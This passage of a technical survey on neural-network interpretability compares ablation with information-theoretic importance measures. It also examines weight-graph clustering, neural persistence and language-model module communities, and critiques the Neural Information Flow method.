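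Some of the positive evidence is also weaker than it looks. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had almost no effect. Any measure that separates active neurons from inactive ones would give the same result. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy classification, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. The measures identified useful neurons, but did not show how many of them the network needed.

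### Why single and group removals disagree

The damage from removing several neurons is not always the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Take the two identical dog neurons. With a threshold of 0.5, removing either one does no harm, but removing both does. With a threshold of 1.5, removing either one ruins the output and removing the other does no further harm, so adding the single effects gives twice the true damage. Amjad and colleagues chose cumulative removal because most networks have far more neurons than they need, and removing just one therefore often does no harm even when removing several would.

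The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, while Amjad and colleagues found that averages did slightly less damage in a few cases.

Patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a different input, can give yet another result. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if a sum is positive and "no" otherwise, and two neurons contribute −0.5 each. Removing one leaves −0.5, so the output stays "no". If each neuron contributes +1 on another input, patching in that value for either one gives +0.5 and flips the output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, for any number of components from two upwards, there are cases where patching any one of them flips the output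 but removing any one does not.

### Can information flow predict interventions?

Venkatesh and colleagues tried to build a measure that predicts the effect of an intervention. For a message M, such as the correct label, they define the flow through a neuron V as

F(V) = max over S of I(M; V | S)

where S is any set of neurons in the same layer, including the empty set, and the bar means that the activations in S are already known. The maximum gives credit to neurons that are informative only together with others. For each outgoing edge, they multiply the flow by the absolute value of the weight, so the neuron with no outgoing weight gets a score of zero. The gate neuron still scores zero, though, and two identical neurons both get full credit.

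To estimate the flow, they trained classifiers to predict the message from the activations. If the message is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a classifier predicts it correctly 90% of the time, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about it, the same as the noisy copy in the first section. They estimated the conditional information by subtracting one such lower bound from another, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

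They tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex, and measured the network's bias as the information its output carried about the attribute. In 100 networks with three hidden neurons each, trained on artificial data, removing edges with more information flow tended to reduce accuracy or bias more, but with a lot of scatter. They then gradually weakened the neurons or edges that carried the most information about the attribute relative to the label. This lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they reversed the ranking as a control, bias rose.

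The relation was stronger on US census data, where networks predicted whether a person's income was high. But in a network for MNIST with five hidden layers of six neurons, flow predicted the effect of removing a single edge very poorly. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that one edge rarely matters in such a large network. This is discouraging, because 30 hidden neurons is tiny by current standards. Weakening groups of neurons or edges still produced trade-offs like those in the other networks. Part of this success may come from the weights in the edge scores, because a large weight has a strong effect whatever information it transmits. Ranking edges by weight alone would show how much the information adds.

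### Measuring information under random activations

Another approach is to intervene first and measure information afterwards. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, set all neurons in a layer to independent random values, spread evenly over their range, and measure the mutual information between that layer and the next. They call this effective information:

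EI = I(L₁; L₂), with L₁ set at random

Setting neurons independently at random avoids crediting a neuron with influence when it is only correlated with the neurons that have it. Suppose neurons A and B are both active exactly when the input shows a dog, and a later neuron C copies A but has no connection to B. On real photographs, B and C always agree, so their mutual information is as high as that between A and C. When the experimenter sets A and B independently at random, C still follows A, but the mutual information between B and C falls to zero. Any information that remains must come from the influence of one layer on the next.

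Marrow and colleagues also express a layer's effective information as its sensitivity minus its degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information that each connection would transmit on its own. Degeneracy is the amount lost because several connections lead to the same neuron, making it hard to tell which one caused a change. In small networks trained on MNIST and a standard dataset of iris flowers, effective information changed most while the loss was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat during overfitting.

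The intervention solves the problem of shared causes but not that of binning. For a single connection, effective information first rises with the weight and then falls, peaking at a weight of about 2.72 for a sigmoid neuron and 1 for a ReLU neuron. Saturation explains the fall for the sigmoid. A ReLU neuron doesn't saturate at high values, so its peak probably reflects the fixed range of the bins. The estimates also required 10 million random samples, even with the MNIST images shrunk to 25 pixels and layers of six neurons.

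Effective information measures how strongly one layer can influence the next under all possible activations, many of which never occur on real inputs. It does not account for whether that influence is related to the class. Marrow and colleagues did not test whether the measure predicts the damage caused by removing neurons.

### Neurons in language models

Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original question. Their prompts contained a website's name and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. In five models, they used ablation to find attention heads that this task depends on. (An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings in information from other tokens.) They treated each number in a head's output as a neuron. They then ranked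 the neurons in these heads twice, once by how much information each carried about whether the prompt was a retrieval question or simple arithmetic, and once by how much removing it lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The table also shows how well the neuron that ranked first by ablation could identify retrieval prompts. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | Score on similar data | Score on new data |
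|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron whose removal did the most damage was hardly better at identifying the prompts than a random neuron from the same head (0.633 on average). Detectors that used whole heads scored at least 0.971 on the new data.

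However, agreement on the top neuron is a strict test. Retrieval questions and arithmetic are easy to tell apart, so several neurons may carry nearly the full bit needed to distinguish them. In that case, which one ranks first is almost arbitrary. A correlation over all neurons in the selected heads would be more informative.

Ranking neurons by the damage their removal causes may be unreliable too. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from the feed-forward layers of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss on its written reasoning. Removing one neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Mishra then ranked the neurons separately on two halves of the data. The correlation between the rankings was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37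 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The ranking of single neurons in this model is therefore too unreliable to compare with how much information they carry.

Removing a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 90% of Mishra's groups, but the effects of removing each neuron alone added up to a negative number in every group. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. However, these individual effects are smaller than the rounding error, and a slight bias in each measurement would add up over 100 neurons, so the negative sums may not be real.

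Redundancy is a better-supported explanation for why removing a single neuron does so little. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), disabling one unit that separates function words (such as "the") from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the same distinction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Redundancy also limits how much removals affect probes. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected between 53 and 92 neurons that help identify machine-written text and replaced their activations with averages. For text by GPT-4, this lowered the accuracy of a probe with access to all 9,216 neurons by only 0.03 percentage points.

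### Learned features, heads and layers

Other studies use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked the features in one layer by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this was far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

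Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two was smaller on data that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, where removing 28 features flipped 12% and 8.5% of the answers respectively. Ranking features by activity as well as alignment raised the share of flipped answers from 6% to almost 18%. Much of the mismatch therefore came from ranking by alignment alone, which gives a high score even to a feature that is almost never active.

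Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma-2 models on two properties. The input score is high if the words that activate a feature are also the words its direction promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both. For example, a feature active on the word "primary" could not steer the model towards that topic, while one inactive on "hair" could make it write about hair.

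Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled how often steering produced the intended words. On a separate benchmark, filtering by output score improved results from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. A feature with a low output score may still matter, because an early feature can affect the answer through later layers without promoting its own words.

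Even a feature with a clear effect may not be necessary for a correct answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits on average and had almost no effect on prompts with other names. Yet with fifteen such features removed, the model answered 98% of prompts correctly. As in the image classifiers studied by Zhou and colleagues, removal has a specific effect that is not visible in an overall score.

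Attention heads show a similar gap between information and effect. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many heads carry information about whether a model's answer is correct, but that only a few of them change the answer when intervened on. Heads are large enough that removing them has a measurable effect, but their ranking by importance depends on how researchers define damage. In Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter model, one ranking of the 336 heads used the loss on the final answer, and another used the loss on the reasoning before it. Removing the 40 lowest-ranked heads left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower under the first ranking than under the second. The model had already stated the answer in its reasoning and only had to copy it, so the loss on the final answer was a poor measure of which heads the reasoning needed.

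A neuron's activity sometimes does predict the damage caused by removing it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are active mainly for particular languages, and measured the damage to each language when they were removed. The damage was most language-specific for the highest-ranked neurons, and became steadily less specific as lower-ranked neurons were added. Layers that carry the most information can also be among the most influential. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of wording associated with gender, probes for the wording were most accurate at layer 5, and swapping activations between differently worded prompts had the largest effects in layers 0 to 7. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping an entire early layer changes almost everything that the later layers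 receive.

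## Clusters in the graph of a network's weights and modules

Removing a single neuron often changes little because other neurons duplicate its work, so a group of neurons may be a better unit to study. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups using only the learned weights of image classifiers.

### Cutting the weight graph

Filan and colleagues treat every neuron in a fully connected network as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph therefore omits the signs of the weights. It also omits each neuron's bias, the constant added to its sum. In a convolutional network, each node is a filter, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights that connect two filters.

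They score a division into groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

For each group Xᵢ, W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave the group, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its nodes' strengths. A lower score means the groups are better separated. In the first section's graph of two triangles, one edge leaves each triangle and each triangle has a vol of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. Moving D into the group with A, B and C raises the n-cut to 2/10 + 2/4 = 0.70.

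Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge-ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that this edge leads out of the group. For the triangles, it is 1/7.

Finding the best division of a large graph would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It gives each node a few coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges. Strongly connected nodes get similar coordinates, and the method then groups nodes whose coordinates are close. In the example, the first informative coordinate is 1 for A and B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D, and −1 for E and F, which separates the two triangles. For the neural networks, Filan and colleagues set the number of clusters to 12.

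### Trained, untrained and shuffled networks

As a control, they shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result and repeated this 50 times. Any difference in n-cut between the trained and shuffled networks must come from how training arranged the weights within the layers.

The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each setting and measured them before and after pruning, which here meant gradually removing the smallest weights until 90% were gone. With random initial weights, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4. The results for MNIST were:

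| Training | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, then pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, then pruning | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

(L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, by their absolute values and their squares respectively.)

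Pruning greatly lowered the trained networks' n-cut, but it lowered their shuffled copies' n-cut almost as much, so most of the fall came from having fewer weights. Dropout widened the gap in n-cut between the trained networks and their copies, which is surprising because dropout encourages each neuron to rely on many others. Shuffled L1 networks had a very low n-cut, probably because few large weights remain and scattering them leaves small groups that are almost disconnected. Filan and colleagues saw such fragments in some L2 networks and retrained those networks, because the low score gave little information about the rest of each network.

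The clusters are weak even in the best case. An n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of a typical cluster's edge strength leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Small ones trained on MNIST were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, except when trained with an L2 penalty and no pruning. A larger one for CIFAR-10 was reliably more clusterable than its copies only when the researchers used both dropout and pruning. Six published ImageNet classifiers all had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the difference could be tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 for its copies, a difference of 1.4% that was statistically clear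 only because the copies' n-cuts varied so little.

To find out where the clusters come from, Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 60,000 random images with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning they had almost the same n-cut as their shuffled copies (9.34 and 9.33). Ten networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 random images memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore develop when a network learns, even if it only memorises arbitrary labels. Filan and colleagues then kept the pattern of connections fixed and shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning. The trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these copies, so the arrangement of strong and weak connections also affects clusterability.

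One hypothesis is that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things. To test this, researchers trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two narrowed digits placed side by side. These networks exceeded their shuffled copies in clusterability by more than did networks that saw two digits of the same class and had to name it. After pruning, the differences were 0.72 and 0.11. However, mixing two unrelated datasets did not make networks more clusterable than training on the easier dataset alone.

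Clusterability does not predict accuracy in these networks. Filan and colleagues assigned the hidden neurons to ten groups before training and made the initial weights stronger within groups than between them. After training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without this initialization, while test accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4%.

### Do the clusters do distinct jobs?

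A cluster in the weight graph may or may not have its own function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided each cluster by layer, disabled one part at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They clustered both the weight graph and a correlation graph.

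They summarised the comparison in two ways. The first number is high if unusually many clusters rank near the top of their comparison groups, and is about 0.98 by chance. The second describes the average cluster. It is 1 if removing the cluster does as much damage as removing a random group, and 1.2 if it does about 1.5 times as much. For clusters in the weight graph of the whole network, the results were:

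| Network | Clusters near the top | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

Every network had some unusually important clusters, but in three of the five the average cluster mattered less than a random group. The method is therefore useful for finding candidates to study, which is how Hod and colleagues recommend using it. Comparing each cluster with random groups of the same total weight would help, because removing neurons with large weights may do more damage whether or not they form a cluster.

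The clusters did not specialise in particular classes. In all 20 main comparisons, the average gap between the most and least damaged classes was smaller after removing a cluster than after removing a random group.

There was better evidence that the neurons in a cluster respond to common features of the input. Hod and colleagues optimised an image to excite a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible. In two large ImageNet networks, clusters from the weight graph could be excited about 9% to 22% more strongly than random groups. The advantage was far larger for clusters from the correlation graph in the CIFAR-10 network, but this partly follows from how those clusters were formed, because neurons whose activations vary together are easier to excite with a single image.

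Redundant neurons could produce some of these results, since duplicates tend to fall in the same cluster and are then removed together. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the whole explanation. Correlation graphs should be better than weight graphs at finding duplicates, but their clusters were not reliably more important. Networks trained without dropout, which should contain fewer duplicates, also had important clusters.

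Clusters specialised most clearly in the task with two digits side by side, where nearly all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image. But this task was designed to reward separate processing, and few tasks divide so neatly. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), the modules of a network specialised only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. Even networks with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no specialisation.

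### Rescaling a neuron

The weight graph has a more basic problem. Like a binned estimate of information, it depends on the scale of each neuron, which can change without affecting what the network computes. Take the ReLU neuron from the first section, with inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −0.5, and an output of 0.5. If its outgoing weight is 4, it adds 2 to the next neuron's sum. Now multiply its incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

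| | Incoming weights | Output | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| After | 20 and −5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

The neuron's contribution is the same for every input, since a positive sum becomes ten times as large and a negative one still gives zero. In the graph, however, its incoming edges are now ten times as strong and its outgoing edge a tenth as strong.

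This rescaling can create clusters where there were none, without changing the network's function. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all eight weights are 1. No division into two groups has an n-cut below 1. If we rescale the first hidden neuron as above, and the second in the opposite direction so that its incoming weights are 0.1 and its outgoing weights are 10, the network splits into two clusters. The inputs and the first hidden neuron form one, and the second hidden neuron and the outputs form the other. The edges between the clusters have a total strength of 0.4, and each cluster has a total strength of 40.4, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.4/40.4 = 0.02.

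Comparing a network with shuffled copies does not solve the problem. Rescaling a random half of each hidden layer upwards and the other half downwards would create clusters even in a large untrained network. Neurons with strong outgoing edges would cluster with the neurons in the next layer that have strong incoming edges, because the edges between them would be 100 times as strong as before. Shuffling would break up this pattern, so the untrained network would seem more clusterable than its copies.

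Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, but it does not fix the scale of each neuron. Filan and colleagues corrected for this in an experiment that trained networks with a term rewarding a low n-cut, because training could have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling neurons. After each step, they rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed length, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They describe this correction only for that experiment, not for the main comparisons with shuffled copies. Repeating those comparisons on rescaled networks would be simple and would show how much of the difference remains.

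*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also scales each neuron's incoming weights to a fixed length before clustering. This removes the effect of the neuron's own scale, but the relative sizes of its incoming weights still depend on the scales of the neurons in the previous layer.

Rescaling does not affect Hod and colleagues' correlation graphs, because multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number does not change how they correlate with another neuron's. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference overall between clusters from the weight graphs and clusters from the correlation graphs, which is some reassurance about the weight graphs. Removing a cluster also tests the function the network computes, so rescaling affects which clusters the researchers test but not how much removing a given cluster damages the network.

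The symmetry is well known in other areas. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines it formally, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that it has undermined earlier measures of the breadth of loss minima. However, *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling changes how fast a neuron's incoming weights train relative to its outgoing ones. A weight graph may therefore contain information about how a network will learn, beyond what is determined by the function it currently computes.

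### Node strength and neural persistence

Two simpler measures on weight graphs have similar difficulties. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) computed the strength of each neuron as the sum of its signed incoming and outgoing weights. They trained hundreds to thousands of ReLU networks of each kind on MNIST and grouped them by test accuracy. When the initial weights were small, the strengths in more accurate networks spread further from zero, and in a few layers they formed two separate peaks. The weights themselves differed much less between accurate and inaccurate networks.

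Many of the less accurate networks had stopped training early, so the spread may largely reflect how long a network has trained. The pattern also depended on the initial weights. When these were larger, the most accurate fully connected networks had a narrower spread. Node strength also depends on the scale of the weights, and rescaling the neuron above changes its strength from 2 − 0.5 + 4 = 5.5 to 20 − 5 + 0.4 = 15.4.

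In *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (2024), La Malfa and colleagues point out that such measures ignore the input data, and they add one that uses it. They multiply each of a neuron's incoming weights by the activation it receives and add the results, which gives the neuron's ordinary sum before its activation function. This shows what a neuron does on real inputs, but rescaling still changes it, from 0.5 to 5 in the example.

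The other measure, neural persistence, comes from topology, the study of how the parts of a shape connect. *Neural Persistence* (2018) proposed it as a measure of a network's complexity. The calculation takes the absolute value of every weight and divides it by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. In each layer's graph, it then adds edges from strongest to weakest and keeps only those that join two parts not yet connected. When all the neurons are connected, the score is

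√(1 + Σ (1 − w)²)

where the sum runs over the strengths w of the edges it kept. (The published scores also adjust for the size of the layer.) The score is low when strong edges alone connect everything. The network's score is the average over layers.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with four weights of 1 and two of 0.1. If the strong edges reach all five neurons, the calculation keeps those four edges and the score is 1. If the strong edges come from only two of the inputs, the third input can join only through a weak edge, and the score is √(1 + 0.9²) ≈ 1.35. The score therefore depends on where the large weights are as well as their size.

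*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) used shuffling to separate the effect of the weights' variance from the effect of where the large weights are placed. In classifiers with a single layer of weights, shuffling the weights changed the neural persistence score a lot, so placement mattered. Among classifiers trained on the same dataset, placement was similar, and the logarithm of the variance of the weights explained about 99% of the differences in the score.

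In deeper networks, the placement of weights mattered only in the first layer. Shuffling the weights in later layers usually changed the score by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different starting point. For those layers, neural persistence contained little information beyond the variance of the weights.

This is consistent with the finding that trained networks are more clusterable than shuffled ones. Neural persistence treats each layer separately, while a cluster can extend over several layers, and shuffling breaks the alignment between layers. The networks Girrbach and colleagues studied also used no dropout or pruning, and without these the difference in n-cut was small.

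The original proposal was to use the growth of neural persistence to decide when to stop training, which would be useful without validation data. Girrbach and colleagues found that the variance of the weights worked about as well. Using variance, training stopped two epochs later on average, with slightly higher test accuracy. They also designed a version of neural persistence that follows paths through the whole network and depends less on variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop. They conclude that it remains difficult to judge without data whether a network will generalise.

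### Modules, datasets and skills in Llama 2

Language models have too many weights to analyse neuron by neuron in this way. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) instead used whole weight matrices, or modules, as nodes. They studied three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, another model derived from Llama. Each layer has seven modules, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part.

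Their graph does not use the connections between modules. It links two modules if they seem to matter for the same skills, and the researchers built it in four steps:

1. They took a list of 53 skills from cognitive science, in four categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled up to 100 questions in each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills that each question requires.
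2. For each dataset, they estimated how much removing each weight would raise the model's loss, and pruned the weights that mattered least. A module's importance for the dataset is the fraction of its weights that survive, multiplied by 1 minus the change in accuracy.
3. To link a skill to a module, they multiplied the number of questions that need the skill by the module's importance, and added up the results over all datasets.
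4. To link two modules, they multiplied their links to each skill and added up the products.

For example, suppose 60 questions in one dataset and 10 in another require planning. On the first dataset, a module keeps 80% of its weights and accuracy changes by 10 percentage points, so its importance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. On the second dataset, it keeps 50% and accuracy does not change, so its importance is 0.5. Its link to planning is 60 × 0.72 + 10 × 0.5 = 48.2.

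The correction for accuracy is the same for every module, so it does not help show which modules a dataset depends on. It only reduces the influence of datasets on which pruning did more damage, although those may be the ones for which the pruned weights mattered.

Bhandari and colleagues searched for communities in the graph of modules with the Louvain method, which looks for divisions with high modularity. They ran it 100 times and combined the results, because runs can differ. The communities had significantly different mixes of skills, but this is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because the links between modules were calculated from skills. Most modules also had links to several communities.

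A second graph links skills that depend on the same modules. Its communities matched the four cognitive categories no better than chance. The main measure of agreement is based on how many pairs of skills are together in both groupings or apart in both. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, and it was between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning.

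One possible reason is that these models do not organise skills the way psychologists do. Poor labels may be another. The list of skills includes auditory processing speed and echoic memory (a brief memory for sounds), which hardly apply to written questions, and another language model decided which skills each question needs. The result is evidence against this mapping, but it does not show that the models lack specialised parts.

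In a more direct test, the researchers matched each dataset to the community of modules with the most similar mix of skills, then fine-tuned only those modules. For comparison, they fine-tuned an equal number of random modules, all the modules, or none. Fine-tuning all the modules gave the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights more than fine-tuning random modules did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

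The experiment shows that these communities are of little practical use for choosing which modules to train. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that knowledge in these models is distributed, and compare them to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised regions depend heavily on one another. The experiment does not establish this, because each random module was of the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away, so it may have had a similar function. Fine-tuning also measures how well modules can learn a task, and a module may learn a task easily without having contributed to it before. A better test of specialisation would be to remove a community and check whether the matching skills decline most.

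Another way to test a grouping is to check it against components with a known role. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides a graph of attention heads in GPT-2 into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. In all ten runs of the algorithm, the model's five induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier, fell into one community. Five random heads would share a community about 0.2% of the time, although heads that are close together in the model may be more likely to do so. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) groups neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions, then ablates (disables) each group on new prompts to see whether the model's predictions change.

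## Neural Information Flow: a graph whose edges are mutual information

Clusters of weights show how a network's parts group together, but not which input features its predictions depend on. Davis and colleagues tried to show both with one graph. Their method, Neural Information Flow (NIF), which they posted in 2019 and published in 2020, treats each neuron as a node and bases each edge's weight on mutual information. Following the edges from an input feature to a class should then give the feature's importance for that class.

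Neural Information Flow was an early attempt to explain predictions by combining information theory with graph measures. However, its scores do not measure the information that passes from a feature to a class, and the paper's main comparison with other methods contradicts the conclusion Davis and colleagues draw from it.

### Edges, paths and communities

For an input feature Xᵢ and a neuron Q in the next layer, the weight of the edge is

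NIF(Xᵢ,Q) = I(X;Q) − β [ I(Xᵢ;X₁) + … + I(Xᵢ;Xᵢ₋₁) ]

The first term is the information that the whole input X carries about the neuron. The second subtracts a small part of the information that feature i shares with the features listed before it. Davis and colleagues used cross-validation to set β to 0.0005. Edges between later layers follow the same formula, with the neurons of the earlier layer in place of the input features.

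A feature's score for a class is found by multiplying the weights along each path from the feature to the class and adding up the products. Suppose there are two such paths, each through one hidden neuron, with edge weights of 0.5 and 0.8 on one and 0.2 and 0.5 on the other. The score is then 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Two hidden layers of five neurons each give 25 paths between each feature and each class, but multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives the same sums without listing the paths.

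Davis and colleagues also compute each node's betweenness to find neurons that are central to the flow of information. Betweenness depends on shortest paths, but they do not explain how they convert mutual information into distance. To find communities, they maximise a version of modularity with an adjustable resolution, where lower values produce more and smaller communities.

### Single images

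To explain a convolutional network's label for one image, Davis and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, which they estimate from nearest neighbours:

ψ(k) + log N − log(n₁ + 1) − log(n₂ + 1)

N is the number of samples, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. For each sample, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, using both variables together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance on the first variable alone (n₁) and on the second alone (n₂). With 1,000 samples and k = 5, the estimate is 0.59 nats if both counts are 49, and −0.80 nats if both are 99. Low counts mean that samples that are close on one variable tend to be close on the other.

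The first layer's edges connect single pixels to channels (a channel is the output of one filter at all positions). In later layers, the method averages each channel over all positions and treats the average as one neuron. The path rule gives every pixel a score, and the scores form a map of the image. Because of the averaging, only the first layer's edges are specific to individual pixels.

### The experiments on Iris, Banknote and MNIST

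Most of the experiments used two small datasets, Iris and Banknote. The Iris task is to identify which of three species a flower belongs to from four measurements, and the Banknote task is to classify a scanned note as genuine or forged from four features. The networks classified more than 96% of held-out cases correctly.

In the larger Iris network, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central. The other two had activations of zero, so they carried no information. Davis and colleagues set the weights and biases of such neurons to zero without reducing accuracy. When they then removed the edges with the lowest scores, accuracy fell little at first and eventually levelled off at about 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three species.

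This is weak evidence for the measure, because a neuron that always outputs zero is easy to find without estimating mutual information, and removing it cannot change the network's output. The paper reports no control that removes other edges at random or by weight size, and no test of whether the communities have distinct functions.

For MNIST, the paper shows a map of one digit as an example and a table that compares NIF with two other methods.

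### Why the path product is not information

The objections in this part and the next two are calculations from the published formulas and table, not findings of Davis and colleagues.

Suppose an input, a hidden neuron and an output all hold the same two random bits. Each edge has a weight of 2, so the path's score is the product 2 × 2 = 4. But the output carries only 2 bits about the input, and by the data processing inequality it can't carry more than the hidden neuron does. A third such edge would raise the score to 8. If the variables all held the same single bit, the product would be right. With weaker edges it can be too low. For the first section's noisy copy of a noisy copy, the product is 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.28 bits, while the actual mutual information is 0.32 bits.

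A more serious error occurs when the two edges of a path carry different information. Suppose a hidden neuron receives two independent input bits and outputs the first plus twice the second, so its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The output is 1 if that activation exceeds 1.5, which happens exactly when the second bit is 1. The hidden neuron carries 1 bit about the first input, and the output carries 1 bit about the hidden neuron. The path from the first input therefore scores 1, the same as the path from the second, even though the output does not depend on the first input.

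Adding up the paths also counts duplicates more than once. The table uses the mutual information between the two ends of each edge.

| Case | Path score | True information |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables in a chain hold the same two bits | 4 bits² | 2 bits |
| The output uses only the other bit of the hidden neuron | 1 bit² | 0 bits |
| Ten hidden neurons copy one input bit to the output | 10 bits² | 1 bit |

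The product of two amounts in bits is in squared bits, so it isn't an amount of information. Switching to nats would rescale all paths of the same length equally, so their ranking wouldn't change. The redundancy term barely helps with the duplicates, because β is so small that the third score only falls to 9.98.

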